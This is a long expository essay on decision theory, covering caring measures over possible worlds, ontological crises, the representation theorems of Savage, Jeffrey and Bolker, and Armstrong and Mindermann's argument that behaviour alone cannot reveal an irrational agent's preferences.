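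But how much we prepare also depends on what is at stake. A family may practise earthquake drills every month because an earthquake would be dangerous, and still be surprised when one happens. On Matolcsi's account, they shouldn't be surprised, since they had a plan. A defender could say that surprise depends only on the weight we give a world, not on the stakes within it. The weight would then play the same part in our experience as a credence, and it would be unclear why to call it care.

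A reader of Dai's post on probabilities asked why, if the weights are up to us, we shouldn't give all our care to worlds where everything turns out as we wish. Dai answered that people do care about other worlds and want to improve them. He asked whether the reader would spend all their money on lottery tickets if they learned that every possible world is real. Dai's answer describes most people well, but it gives no reason why someone who did care only about the worlds that go as they wish should change their weights.

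The reader thought that experience gave such a reason, since wishing had never worked for him. But his memories also fit possible worlds in which wishing has always failed and will start to work tomorrow, and he can dismiss those worlds only if he already gives them little weight. Ordinary credences have the same problem, the old problem of induction. Someone who believes in a single real world, though, can say that the wishful thinker is probably *mistaken* about it.

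Garrabrant tries to recover part of this. He compares basic beliefs to terminal values, the things we want for their own sake, and derived beliefs to instrumental values, the things we want as a means. Someone who believes the 90% coin is fair can be wrong, because that belief is derived and doesn't follow from their more basic preference for simple worlds. But if the basic preference is terminal, it can't be wrong. Garrabrant accepts that a person who cares only about universes with a god should therefore act as if the god exists, and is not objectively wrong, provided that their idea of a god is logically consistent.

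The two readings therefore differ more in what they imply about disagreement between agents than in how one agent behaves. If weights are credences, at most one of two people who disagree about the god's existence is right. But the two may just have different values if weights are care, and evidence need not make them agree.

### Ontological crises

An agent's preferences are usually about things in its current model of the world. In 2011 Peter de Blanc examined what happens when the agent replaces that model with a better one. Its utility function assigns numbers to states of the old model and may be undefined for states of the new one. He called this an ontological crisis, because an agent's ontology is its list of what the world contains.

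De Blanc considered models with a finite number of states and looked for two maps, one from the old model's states to the new model's and one back. Each map can send a state to several others, with a probability for each. The best maps make the two models behave as similarly as possible, so that mapping a state to the other model, taking an action there and mapping back gives nearly the same result as taking the action in the original model. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to.

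Suppose a robot thinks it is in a corridor with four positions, which have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A natural map matches the two positions nearest each end to their old counterparts and splits the new middle position equally between the two old inner ones, so the new utilities are 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

This works well because the two corridors are so similar. If the robot had cared about ghosts and then adopted a model containing only atoms, some pair of maps would still give the closest match in behaviour, but that match might not preserve anything the robot cared about.

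An agent with preferences over all mathematical structures would avoid the crisis, because it would already have ranked corridors of every length. A discovery would change which structures it could affect, but would never leave its utility function undefined. Dai recommends such preferences as the default for a general decision theory, because we can't rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically (Tegmark's level IV), or that we care about them directly whether or not they do.

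The drawback is that Dai's agent needs translations for all possible discoveries from the beginning, whereas de Blanc's agent needs a new one only when it makes a discovery. A woman who cares about her friends would need a rule for recognising them in any mathematical object, including ones that contain nothing like atoms or places. Dai lists as unsolved the problem of turning vague human preferences into exact preferences over mathematical structures.

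### An unknown digit of pi

People are also uncertain about mathematics, where only one answer is possible. For example, nobody knows whether a digit of pi that hasn't been calculated is even or odd. One test of whether you care about a case is whether you would pay a penny now to save your family from dying in it. Most people would pay a penny for the case where the digit is even and another for the case where it is odd. By this test they care about an impossible world, because one of the two cases is as impossible as 1 + 1 = 3.

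When a reader asked about digits of pi, Garrabrant replied that uncertainty about logic still gets ordinary probabilities, and that only uncertainty about which world one is in becomes a matter of values. He said this was his view for now, and that he might later treat inconsistent universes the same way. Dai's agent similarly uses a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to judge how likely its outputs are to have various consequences. In both versions, the agent's preferences incorporate its beliefs about the world but not its beliefs about mathematics.

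The penny may not show care at all. You might pay for both cases only because you don't know which is impossible, and stop paying for the impossible one once you had calculated the digit. The issue is clearer in counterfactual mugging if the stranger uses the digit instead of a coin. Suppose the digit turns out to be even, and the stranger asks you for $100 because he would have paid you $10,000 if it had been odd. An agent that chose its policy before calculating the digit will pay.

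With a coin, the agent could at least think that someone in the tails world was receiving the money, but with the digit there is no consistent world in which anyone receives it. The best defence of paying is that an agent with this policy would do well over a long series of such digits, since about half of them would be odd. That is a reason to adopt the policy in advance, but it doesn't show that anyone cares about what happens in an impossible world.

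### Evolution and ugly physics

If people care more about simple worlds, that preference must have come from somewhere. A reader of Garrabrant's dialogue asked which of our ancestors first had it, and suggested monkeys, fish and bacteria. Garrabrant answered that evolution produces minds that think in terms of simplicity in worlds where thinking that way works. He said that even bacteria depend on the laws of chemistry staying the same.

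The reader was not satisfied, because bacteria adapt to their own environment and not to a mixture of all possible ones. Once evolution has accumulated a lot of information about one world, it would be wasteful to build minds that start again from a general weighting of all worlds. Dai had made the related point that if we can trust the prior in our genes, it must be because evolution works roughly like Bayesian updating, and we would still need to explain the prior that evolution started from.

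Garrabrant also argued that his preferences about worlds without him don't affect his decisions, so they don't put him at an evolutionary disadvantage. This explains how such preferences could survive, but not why anyone would have them.

Another reader objected to the weights on moral grounds. In the rescue example, a person in the simple world counts four times as much as a person in the complex one, although both may have the same hopes and feel the same pain. The reader thought it made little sense to care less about people because they "run on uglier physics".

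Dai replied that caring about everyone equally can give the same weights. If every possible infinite string of zeros and ones were fed into a computer, an agent could divide its care evenly among the strings, with half going to those that begin with 0 and half to those that begin with 1, and so on for each later digit. If 10 digits are enough to specify a simple universe, one string in 1,024 produces it. If a complex universe takes 13 digits, only one in 8,192 does. People in the simple universe get eight times the weight because there are, in a sense, eight times as many copies of them.

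Garrabrant shared the motive but would not say "more copies", because he recognises no measure of copies apart from the weights he assigns. He has a point, since infinitely many strings begin with either sequence, so simply counting them doesn't make one set larger. Dai's reply makes the weights look fairer, but it still depends on choosing a computer and deciding how much to care about each of its inputs.

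### Greaves and Price on branching worlds

Philosophers of physics have also debated a caring measure. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, when a measurement has two possible results, both happen, each in its own branch of the world. Each branch has a weight, which physicists ordinarily use as a probability. But if you know both results will happen, it is hard to see what you could be uncertain about. In 2004 the philosopher Hilary Greaves proposed that the weights are a caring measure, which sets how much a rational agent should care about her future self in each branch.

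If the branches have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and a physicist can arrange for either her successor in the first to receive $10 or her successor in the second to receive $30, the arithmetic is the same as for the rescue plans. But Dai leaves the weights to the agent, while Greaves requires them to match the ones in the physics.

Huw Price replied that if all the results really happen, the agent can also care about how good and bad outcomes are distributed across the branches. He compared this to the distribution of goods among different people, where it is not irrational to care about more than the weighted total. For example, a parent may prefer giving both children a bicycle to giving neither one, but prefer giving neither one to giving a bicycle to only the elder or only the younger. No weighted sum of each child's benefit can produce this ranking, because each bicycle would have to count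 as bad on its own while the two together counted as good.

If a physicist feels the same way about her successors, no branch weights will represent her preferences. If only one outcome were real, she would have no second successor to compare with the first, so this kind of preference would be much harder to justify.

Price's argument counts against the claim that rationality requires us to care in proportion to the weights. It is a weaker objection to Dai, whose agent generally has a single utility function over the histories of all the programs together, which can include a dislike of inequality between them. Dai notes that these preferences reduce to a set of weights and a utility function only if what the agent wants in one program is independent of what happens in the others. But when they don't reduce this way, the agent has no caring measure that could replace its credences.

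### Matolcsi's allocation of care

Matolcsi's series of posts, *Probabilities and Infinities* (2026), returns to Dai's question. Its first post tries to define probabilities by bets and finds that the probabilities depend on values in unexpected places. One example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. The problem is what probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

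Suppose that at each waking Beauty can choose between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one with probability p. Her probability for heads is the value of p at which she doesn't mind which option she gets. If eating the chocolate twice and forgetting it both times is twice as good as eating it once, the options are equal when 1/2 = p/2 + p, so p is 1/3. If the second identical experience adds nothing, they are equal when 1/2 = p/2 + (1 − (1 − p)²)/2, so p is about 0.38. Beauty can't name a probability by this method until she has decided how much a repeated experience is worth. Matolcsi still uses probabilities for everyday questions, such as whether it will rain, but for more exotic ones he prefers to ask which action would be best.

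In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi agrees with Garrabrant that the weights are a matter of values, but he doesn't love simplicity very much. He would give only about 0.1% of his care to weightings based on mathematical simplicity, and the rest to many others, such as one that favours the most dramatic worlds. He would limit how much each weighting can contribute to his total utility, so that none can dominate through infinite rewards.

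Yet his observations lead him to live much as a believer in simple physics would. He has seen that objects all fall with the same acceleration and that no dragons defy gravity, so he probably isn't in one of the most dramatic worlds and can do little to improve them. He estimates that about 99% of his influence on what he cares about concerns worlds that work roughly as ours appears to, though he admits that the numbers are made up. As in the lamp example, learning changes what he can affect but not how much he cares about each world.

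Matolcsi thinks this freedom also avoids a problem. If we care more about places that are easier to describe, a civilisation could make itself matter more by building the largest golden obelisk in the universe, since "the civilisation with the largest obelisk" is a short description. Rival civilisations would then have a reason to build larger ones. Matolcsi says he wouldn't care more about the winner. But the wishful thinker could claim the same right to adjust the weights whenever the results were unwelcome.

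A later post, *PSA* (2026), calls the caring measure "a bit unmotivated", because our probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on our preferences. It proposes dropping the weights and adding up everything that happens in all possible worlds, using a number system in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. The post concedes that the sum may depend on the order in which we add the worlds. Someone would then have to choose an order, which could be as arbitrary as choosing weights.

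## Savage, Jeffrey and the split between belief and desire

Dai and Garrabrant could treat an agent's basic beliefs as part of what it cares about because its choices depend only on the total weight it gives each possible world, not on how that weight divides into credence and care. We can similarly ask, of anyone with coherent preferences, whether knowing how they rank every option would also tell us what they believe.

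Decision theorists approach the question through representation theorems, which prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions, such as completeness and transitivity, ranks options as if by expected utility. In the classic version by von Neumann and Morgenstern, explained in *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), the options are lotteries with known odds. The preferences then fix the utility of each prize, apart from the scale's zero point and unit. We can't infer any beliefs from them, because the odds are part of the options.

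### Savage's theorem and its constant prizes

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that doesn't start from known odds. His agents choose among "acts", each of which yields some consequence in every possible state of the world. Suppose a woman is about to have a dangerous operation, and her husband considers bets on it. In one state she lives and in the other she dies, and one act is a bet that pays $100 in the first state and nothing in the second. If the husband's ranking of all possible acts meets Savage's axioms, it determines what Samet and Schmeidler (2018), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, call a "unique pair" of probability and utility. (The theorem needs infinitely many states, but we can supply them by adding an endless series of coin tosses.)

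Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains how Savage gets from preferences to probabilities. Suppose a husband can choose between a bet that pays $100 if his wife lives and one that pays $100 if she dies. If he is indifferent between them, Savage infers that he considers the two states equally likely. Savage assumes as an axiom that this test gives the same result whatever the prizes are.

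The inference is sound only if $100 is worth the same to him in both states. Compare two husbands. The first gives his wife an even chance, and m dollars have utility m for him whether she lives or dies. The second gives his wife only a 0.2 chance of living, and m dollars have utility 2.5m for him if she lives and 0.625m if she dies. Here is the expected utility of a bet that pays x dollars if she lives and y dollars if she dies:

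First husband: 0.5 × x + 0.5 × y

Second husband: 0.2 × 2.5x + 0.8 × 0.625y = 0.5x + 0.5y

The two men therefore make the same choice among any set of money bets. Savage's test gives both of them credences of 0.5, although the second has nearly lost hope. (Both may dread her death, but the dread lowers the value of every bet by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which bet they choose.)

*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's axioms don't imply that a prize has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, infinitely many probability functions fit the same preferences. You can take any credences, multiply the credence in each state by a positive number, which can vary by state, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The preferences stay the same if you divide the utilities in each state by the number you used for that state. Savage's pair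 of probability and utility functions is unique only among representations that give each prize the same utility in every state. The paper concludes that no choice could test whether his probabilities are what the agent really believes.

### Aumann's letter

The example of the operation comes from *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987). A husband thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving, but he would rather bet on her survival than on a fair coin, because money will be little comfort to him if she dies. Suppose each bet pays $100, which has utility 100 for him if she lives and 25 if she dies. The bet on her survival is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, and the bet on the coin is worth only 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 25 = 31.25. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to him either way would conclude that he gave her an 80% chance.

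One solution is to describe the consequences more fully, as "having $100 and a living wife" or "having $100 and no wife". *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*, which retells Aumann's case, argues that people generally value whole histories, including the distant future and what happens to others. But Savage's theorem requires preferences between acts that can combine any consequence with any state, so the husband would have to consider an act that gives him a living wife in the state in which she dies.

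Savage wrote back that the difficulty was real but that he was prepared to accept such acts. He said he could contemplate the woman dying in the medical sense and then returning to her husband in good health. Broome gives another example, an act that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin toss can't determine the weather, so to rank this act you have to imagine a world where causes work differently. People may be able to do this as an exercise, but nobody can observe them choosing such an act.

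In 1990 Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed that assuming money has constant utility isn't enough to determine an agent's credences, because the result depends on the currency. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and a trader doesn't mind in which of these cases she receives a dollar. If a dollar has the same utility for her in both cases, she must consider them equally likely. But the same choices also make her indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 150 yen in the second. If the yen has constant utility instead, her credences must be 0.6 and 0.4, since 0.6 × 100 = 0.4 × 150.

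### Jeffrey's propositions

Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) avoids the impossible acts by abolishing the distinction between states and consequences. Jeffrey's agents rank propositions, such as "she lives" or "it will rain tomorrow". Each proposition has a probability, P, and a desirability, des, which is the value of learning that it is true. If A and B can't both be true, then

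des(A or B) = [P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)]

Broome illustrates this with a swim among friends. If the chance of getting cramp is 0.1, and swimming has desirability 10 without cramp and −20 with it, then "I go for a swim" has desirability 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. But "I swim and get cramp" also leaves the outcome uncertain, since you may or may not drown. In Ethan Bolker's axiomatic version of the theory, every proposition divides further in this way, so the value of every proposition depends on the agent's beliefs.

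Bolker's axioms, which he set out for philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967), require a complete and transitive ranking that is also continuous in a certain sense. They also require that "A or B" rank between A and B if the two rank differently, and equal to them if they rank the same. A further condition concerns how preferences reveal probabilities. Suppose you would be equally pleased to win the red bicycle or the blue one in a raffle. If "I've won the red bicycle or nothing" is better news than "I've won the blue bicycle or nothing", you must think the red one likelier. Bolker's condition is that if such a comparison shows the two bicycles to be equally likely with one alternative, it must do so with every other. Broome admits that this axiom is hard to motivate without already assuming expected utility, but he finds Savage's corresponding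 axiom no better.

A preference ordering therefore carries some information about beliefs. Suppose the raffle also has a car as a prize, which you would like even more than a bicycle. "The car or nothing" may still be worse news than "a bicycle or nothing" if you think you are very unlikely to win the car. No one with these preferences can consider the car, a bicycle and nothing equally likely, because "the car or nothing" would then be better news than "a bicycle or nothing".

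### One ordering, two sets of beliefs

The ordering still leaves some beliefs open, and Bolker proved exactly how much freedom remains. If P and des represent someone's preferences, then so do

P′(A) = P(A) × (c × des(A) + d)

des′(A) = (a × des(A) + b) ÷ (c × des(A) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc is greater than 0, so that better news stays better.
- c × des(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probability of T is 1.
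- c × des(A) + d is greater than 0 for every proposition A except the impossible one, so that no probability becomes zero or negative.

Every alternative representation has this form.

If the husband gives his wife an even chance of living, and "she lives" has desirability 1 and "she dies" has desirability −1, then no news at all has desirability 0. With a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5, all three conditions hold if nothing is more desirable than her survival or less desirable than her death. His credence in her survival becomes 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 1) = 0.75, and its desirability becomes 1 ÷ 1.5 = 2/3. His credence in her death becomes 0.25, and its desirability becomes −1 ÷ 0.5 = −2. The table adds two mixed pieces of news that involve a fair coin on which he has bet no money.

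| News | Old credence | Old desirability | New credence | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She lives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| She lives, or the coin lands heads | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.875 | 2/7 |
| No news | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She dies, or the coin lands heads | 0.75 | −1/3 | 0.625 | −2/5 |
| She dies | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

The ranking is the same in both versions. In one, he gives her an even chance, and in the other, he is hopeful but has more to lose. This works because P′ × des′ = a × P × des + b × P, so the products still add up correctly when we combine propositions. The new desirability also always rises with the old one, because ad − bc is positive.

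His credence that the coin lands heads remains 0.5, since that news has desirability 0 and 0.5 × (0.5 × 0 + 1) = 0.5. In general, the ordering fixes how likely equally good pieces of news are relative to one another, but not how likely good news is compared with bad news.

One of Savage's imaginary acts could distinguish the two versions. Suppose the husband could make his wife's life depend on a fair coin instead of the operation. In the first version, the coin toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as no news, so he would be indifferent. In the second, it is worth 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × (−2) = −2/3, so he would refuse. Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey explained the difference between the theories this way. Savage starts from a larger body of preferences, which includes preferences about causally impossible gambles, so he can determine more. Jeffrey thought the main advantage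 of his theory was that his agents can keep their actual beliefs about what causes what.

### Probability and value as two measures

Vladimir Nesov's post *Bayesian utility* (2009) makes this freedom easier to see. For each event, he multiplies the probability, P, by the utility to get a second quantity, Q, which he calls "shouldness", so the event's expected utility is Q ÷ P. Both P and Q add over events that can't happen together, and with suitable scaling Q is also a probability measure. An ordering can therefore be represented by two measures, neither of which is labelled as belief. Nesov concludes that the prior is part of preference.

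Nesov also mixes the two measures. The new P is α times the old P plus (1 − β) times the old Q, and the new Q is β times the old Q plus (1 − α) times the old P. The mixture preserves the ordering if α + β is greater than 1 and all the values remain positive. (Nesov's post gives the condition as α > β, but that would let α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 through, and these values reverse the ordering.)

In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Abram Demski draws each event as an arrow that reaches P units to the right and Q units up, an idea he credits to Garrabrant. Better events have arrows with a greater slope, and rotating all the arrows by the same angle leaves their order unchanged. The tips of the husband's two arrows move from (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) to (0.75, 0.5) and (0.25, −0.5). This change is a sideways slant rather than a rotation, but Bolker's family of transformations includes both.

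Demski's own example is a true rotation. A traveller can go left or right, and two worlds are equally likely. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth 0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. The traveller is also unsure which path he will take, and gives each of the four combinations of world and path a probability of 0.25. Going left has an expected value of 0.25 and going right −0.25.

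If we turn the arrows anticlockwise by 30 degrees, going left is worth 0.97 and going right 0.29, so he still goes left. But his beliefs are now strange, because he has only a 25% chance of being in Left World if he goes left, compared with 69% if he goes right. The two paths in Left World now differ in value by 4 instead of 2, which makes up for the worse odds. Demski agrees that the correlation between the traveller's action and the world is peculiar, but says that it follows from the axioms.

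Readers disagreed about how much the picture proves. One objected that if we start with only a preference ordering, our only reason to think the denominator is a probability is that we called it one. Another preferred to justify probabilities first, by what makes beliefs coherent, and to introduce utility later. A third found a comparison with finance helpful. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, but an extra dollar is worth twice as much to investors in a slump. They will pay twice as much for a dollar in the slump as for one in the boom, just like investors who value the two dollars equally and believe the slump has a probability of 2/3. Traders routinely use these adjusted, "risk-neutral" probabilities to set prices, without assuming that anyone believes them.

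### Why unbounded desirability restores uniqueness

The best and worst news the husband could receive determine how far his credence can shift. With a = d = 1 and b = 0 held fixed, his credence in his wife's survival is 0.5 × (1 + c). Bolker's third condition requires 1 + c × des(A) to be positive for every A. If all desirabilities lie between −1 and 1, c can be anything between −1 and 1, so his credence can be any number between 0 and 1.

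If other news could be as good as 2 or as bad as −4, c must lie between −0.5 and 0.25, and his credence between 0.25 and 0.625. If nothing limits how good the news can be but −4 is still the worst, c can't be negative, so his credence must lie between 0.5 and 0.625. If desirability has no limit in either direction, c must be 0, because any other value would give some proposition a negative probability. The credences are then fixed, and only the zero point and unit of the desirabilities can change.

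Most other theories exclude unbounded utility because of the St Petersburg paradox. The paradox involves a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. If the utility of the prizes also doubles, each possible length of the game adds the same amount to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. The game depends on attaching chosen probabilities to prizes, and Jeffrey's agents don't rank such gambles. In his theory, propositions can get better without limit but be so improbable that the expected utility stays finite.

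Uniqueness is possible, but it depends on an odd fact about what someone values. Broome observes that desirability without an upper limit "need not imply extreme desirability", since a different choice of a, b, c and d can give it an upper limit. Only preferences unbounded both above and below have no bounded representation, and he finds no intuitive account of what makes preferences unbounded in this way. It isn't enough that there is always something better and something worse. It would be surprising if we could know what the husband believes about the operation only because his ranking included prospects that were better and worse, without limit, than anything at stake in the hospital.

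### Demski's case against utility functions

A defender of the preference definition could accept this result and identify the agent with the ordering. Demski argues for something close to this in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He keeps expected utility but rejects what he calls "reductive utility", the view that an agent's preferences come from a function that computes a number from a complete description of a physical world. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent's expectations about propositions must be coherent, but they don't have to be expectations *of* any function on worlds.

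One advantage is that the agent doesn't need to know what the world is ultimately made of, or to have translations of its preferences ready for every possible discovery, as Dai's agent does. Another is that the agent can have simple wishes that don't correspond to any computable function. Suppose someone wants a certain button to be pressed some day. A program that reads the history of the world can report success when it reaches the press, but if nobody ever presses the button, the program reads forever. The person can still judge that a press is likely and revise this judgement as the years pass.

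A reviewer of the essay doubted that we need such preferences, and suggested that theorists should first understand the computable ones thoroughly. In discussing the rotation, Demski says that people can compare events fairly easily but can hardly compare entire worlds. He also concedes that it may be absurd to require a preference between *any* two events, including events the agent can't control.

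If an agent is nothing more than its preference ordering, the husband who thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving and the one who thinks she has a 75% chance are the same agent, described in two ways. This is hard to believe, because they would give different answers if the surgeon asked how likely she was to live, and only one answer could match her actual chances.

### Comparative belief as a second starting point

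The surgeon's question suggests a remedy. Joyce (1999), a philosopher who defends causal decision theory, takes judgements of likelihood as basic alongside preferences. His representation theorem starts from both probability and preference, each under a supposition. For example, we might ask the husband how likely his wife is to recover, and how much he would welcome it, supposing that she has a particular surgeon.

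A single judgement of likelihood can settle the husband's case. As we saw, the coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads under every version of his preferences. If he also considers his wife exactly as likely to live as the coin is to land heads, then 0.5 × (1 + c) = 0.5, so c = 0 and only the first version remains. If he considers her survival more likely, c is positive, and we can narrow it down as closely as we like by comparing her survival with series of coin tosses.

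Samet and Schmeidler show another way to obtain more information, within Savage's theory. They use the pair of probability and utility to represent a family of desirability rankings of events. The value of learning that an event has happened depends on what you have at stake in it. "She lives" is better news for a man if he has bet on her survival than if he has bet against it. A single ranking allows Bolker's transformation, but the same probabilities have to fit the rankings for many different stakes, and in general only one set of probabilities does. This method requires knowing how the man would rank the events under stakes that he doesn't actually have.

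Joyce's approach is a problem for anyone who hopes to define agents by their preferences. The judgements of likelihood don't come from the preferences, so the definition would have to include them separately. And if we infer these judgements from the husband's bets, we again need to know how much the money is worth to him in each state.

### Preferences as mental states

The "revealed preference" view, which began with Paul Samuelson in 1938, treats preferences as nothing more than patterns of choice. In 2016 Franz Dietrich and Christian List defended "mentalism", which treats preferences and beliefs as inner states. They compare these states to electrons, which physicists also can't observe directly. On this view, the husband's choices are evidence about his beliefs, but so are his answers to the surgeon and his surprise at the result. His choices alone don't settle what he believes, but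 this is no more worrying than any other case in which one kind of evidence isn't enough.

Jeffrey's theory needs something like mentalism anyway, because nobody can choose whether most of the propositions in it are true. The husband, for example, can't choose whether his wife lives. Even when a proposition describes one of the agent's own acts, its desirability may differ from its merits as a choice. Broome considers a dilemma that you share with a twin who thinks very much like you. Each of you can act nicely or nastily, without influencing the other. You get 5 if you are both nice, 1 if you are both nasty, 7 if only you are nasty and 0 if only your twin is nasty.

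Suppose the chance that you and your twin act alike is 0.9, whichever way you act. Learning that you will act nicely is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and learning that you will act nastily is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. So acting nicely is better news, although acting nastily would earn you more whatever your twin does. Broome, like most people, thinks you should act nastily. He concludes that Jeffrey's theory is better understood as a theory of value than of decision, and he accepts that "prefer" has one sense for value and another for decision. Someone who watched you act nastily would learn only what you prefer in the decision sense.

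Mentalists also have to explain which numbers represent a person's actual beliefs. *Realism and representations in decision theory* describes several ways to transform a scale of probabilities, such as multiplying every number by 10 or bending the scale so that it keeps its order but not its spacing. If we change the rule for combining beliefs with utilities to match, the new numbers give the same preferences. A mentalist can reply that multiplying by 10 is as harmless as switching from metres to feet. The bent scale is a bigger problem because it can change whether one event is *twice* as likely as another, and the mentalist has to point to something in the person's thinking that determines which answer is correct.

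### Reading beliefs from assigned goals

If we know what an agent wants, we can use its choices to find out what it believes. Levine gives the example of a doctor with two treatments for a disease. Treatment A can help only if a hidden factor is 1, and treatment B only if it is 0. An experimenter sets the factor to 1 with some probability and to 0 otherwise, and the doctor is told this probability.

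Suppose the doctor switches from B to A when the probability of 1 passes 0.4. At that point, the doctor must consider the two treatments equally good, so 0.4 × A's success rate = 0.6 × B's success rate. If the doctor believes that A works 90% of the time when it can help, they must believe that B works 60% of the time when it can help. But this assumes that the doctor values all cures equally. If they value cures by B 1.5 times as much, perhaps because B has fewer side effects, the figure for B is only 40%. The method gives the right answer only if we know the doctor's utilities.

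In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) solve this by assigning the agent its goals. Their agent is a policy that takes a goal as one of its inputs, and they assume that, for a wide range of goals, its chance of success isn't too far below the best possible. They prove that one can then work out an accurate model of the environment from the policy alone.

The method works roughly as follows. Suppose a robot slips on a quarter of its steps from one icy square. We give it the goal of taking 100 steps from that square, returning after each one, and let it aim either to slip at most k times or to slip more than k times. Its first move must show which it has chosen. A competent robot will aim for more than k slips when k is very small and at most k when k is large, switching at around k = 25. From this we can infer that it acts as if the chance of slipping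 were about 25%. The error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of steps in the goal, so a goal of 400 steps gives an estimate about twice as precise. According to Levine, the bound on the error shrinks at this rate even for agents that usually fail.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe all of them, and that the agent never chooses at random. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other, or the robot might be unable to return to the icy square. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that sometimes choose at random. It also shows that less general agents contain enough information to work out a model.

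These results are of limited help to the husband. The model is accurate because the agent succeeds, so the method finds true beliefs and isn't designed for someone who acts on a mistaken view of an operation. It also works only because the agent will pursue whatever goal the experimenter assigns. Such an agent gets its preferences from outside, so it is a poor example for the claim that an agent's preferences make it the agent it is. The proof also doesn't show that the agent represents the model internally, let alone how, a limit Levine notes in an earlier theorem that uses the doctor's method.

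Levine adds that when both the goal and the model are unknown, nobody can recover them from behaviour without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the problem to agents whose choices aren't coherent.

### Goals as probability distributions

Levine's survey also describes active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a goal looks just like a belief. An agent has a "goal distribution", g, which gives higher probability to the observations the agent would more like to make. The agent tries to avoid observations that would be surprising if g were a forecast. In Levine's example, a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising in this sense, so it puts on a coat.

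The logarithm of a goal distribution gives a utility function, and a bounded utility function on observations can be turned back into a distribution. For the heater that prefers 20 degrees, we gave 20, 19 and 18 degrees the utilities 0, −1 and −2. If these are the only possible readings, they correspond to goal probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the utilities would change these probabilities to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, but an agent that only maximised expected utility would make the same choices.

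Active inference adds a second term, which rewards the agent for observations it expects to be informative about hidden facts. Suppose two rooms are equally likely to be at 20 degrees, but only one has a window that shows whether it is snowing. An agent that maximises utility based on temperature alone is indifferent between the rooms if nothing it will ever do depends on the snow. The active-inference agent prefers the room with the window. It weighs information against its goals on a common scale, so doubling the utilities can now change its choices, for instance by making it give up the view for a slightly warmer room.

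In this formulation, the agent's beliefs and goals are both probability distributions. They again differ in that the agent revises only its beliefs to fit the evidence. When its observations disagree with its goals, it acts on the world instead. Levine points out that if we replaced the goal distribution with the agent's own forecast, the agent would look for the most predictable place it could find, such as a dark and quiet room.

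## Armstrong and Mindermann on agents that make mistakes

Savage's and Jeffrey's agents are coherent, so they always choose the option that is best given their own beliefs and preferences. Real people forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge odds, so anyone who wants to know what they prefer has to decide which of their choices were mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour alone can't show which choices were mistakes, even if we favour simple explanations.

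Armstrong and Mindermann write about inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to work out people's goals from what they do. Its methods usually assume that people choose the best action, perhaps with random slips, but human mistakes aren't random.

### Three people who always go left

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two functions. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's skill and biases. If p(R) is the policy we observe, the pair (p, R) is "compatible" with it. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching longer can't help.

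Suppose a woman turns left at every fork in the road. At least three pairs are compatible with her policy:

- She loves going left and is competent. Left has reward 1 and right has reward 0, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- She hates going left and is perverse. Left has reward −1 and right has reward 0, and her planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
- She is a creature of habit. Every action has reward 0, and her planner's output is "left" whatever the rewards are.

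Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the policy. The woman's policy is therefore compatible with her wanting anything, including to visit a lighthouse that she could reach only by turning right. This goes further than McGregor and colleagues' result that every deterministic policy is optimal for something, since the woman's policy need not be optimal for what she wants.

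Ignorance of this kind can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a robot has to drive the woman down one of the two roads. If it picks left, and she values left at −1 and right at 1, she loses 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that no strategy can reduce the worst possible loss by more than half.

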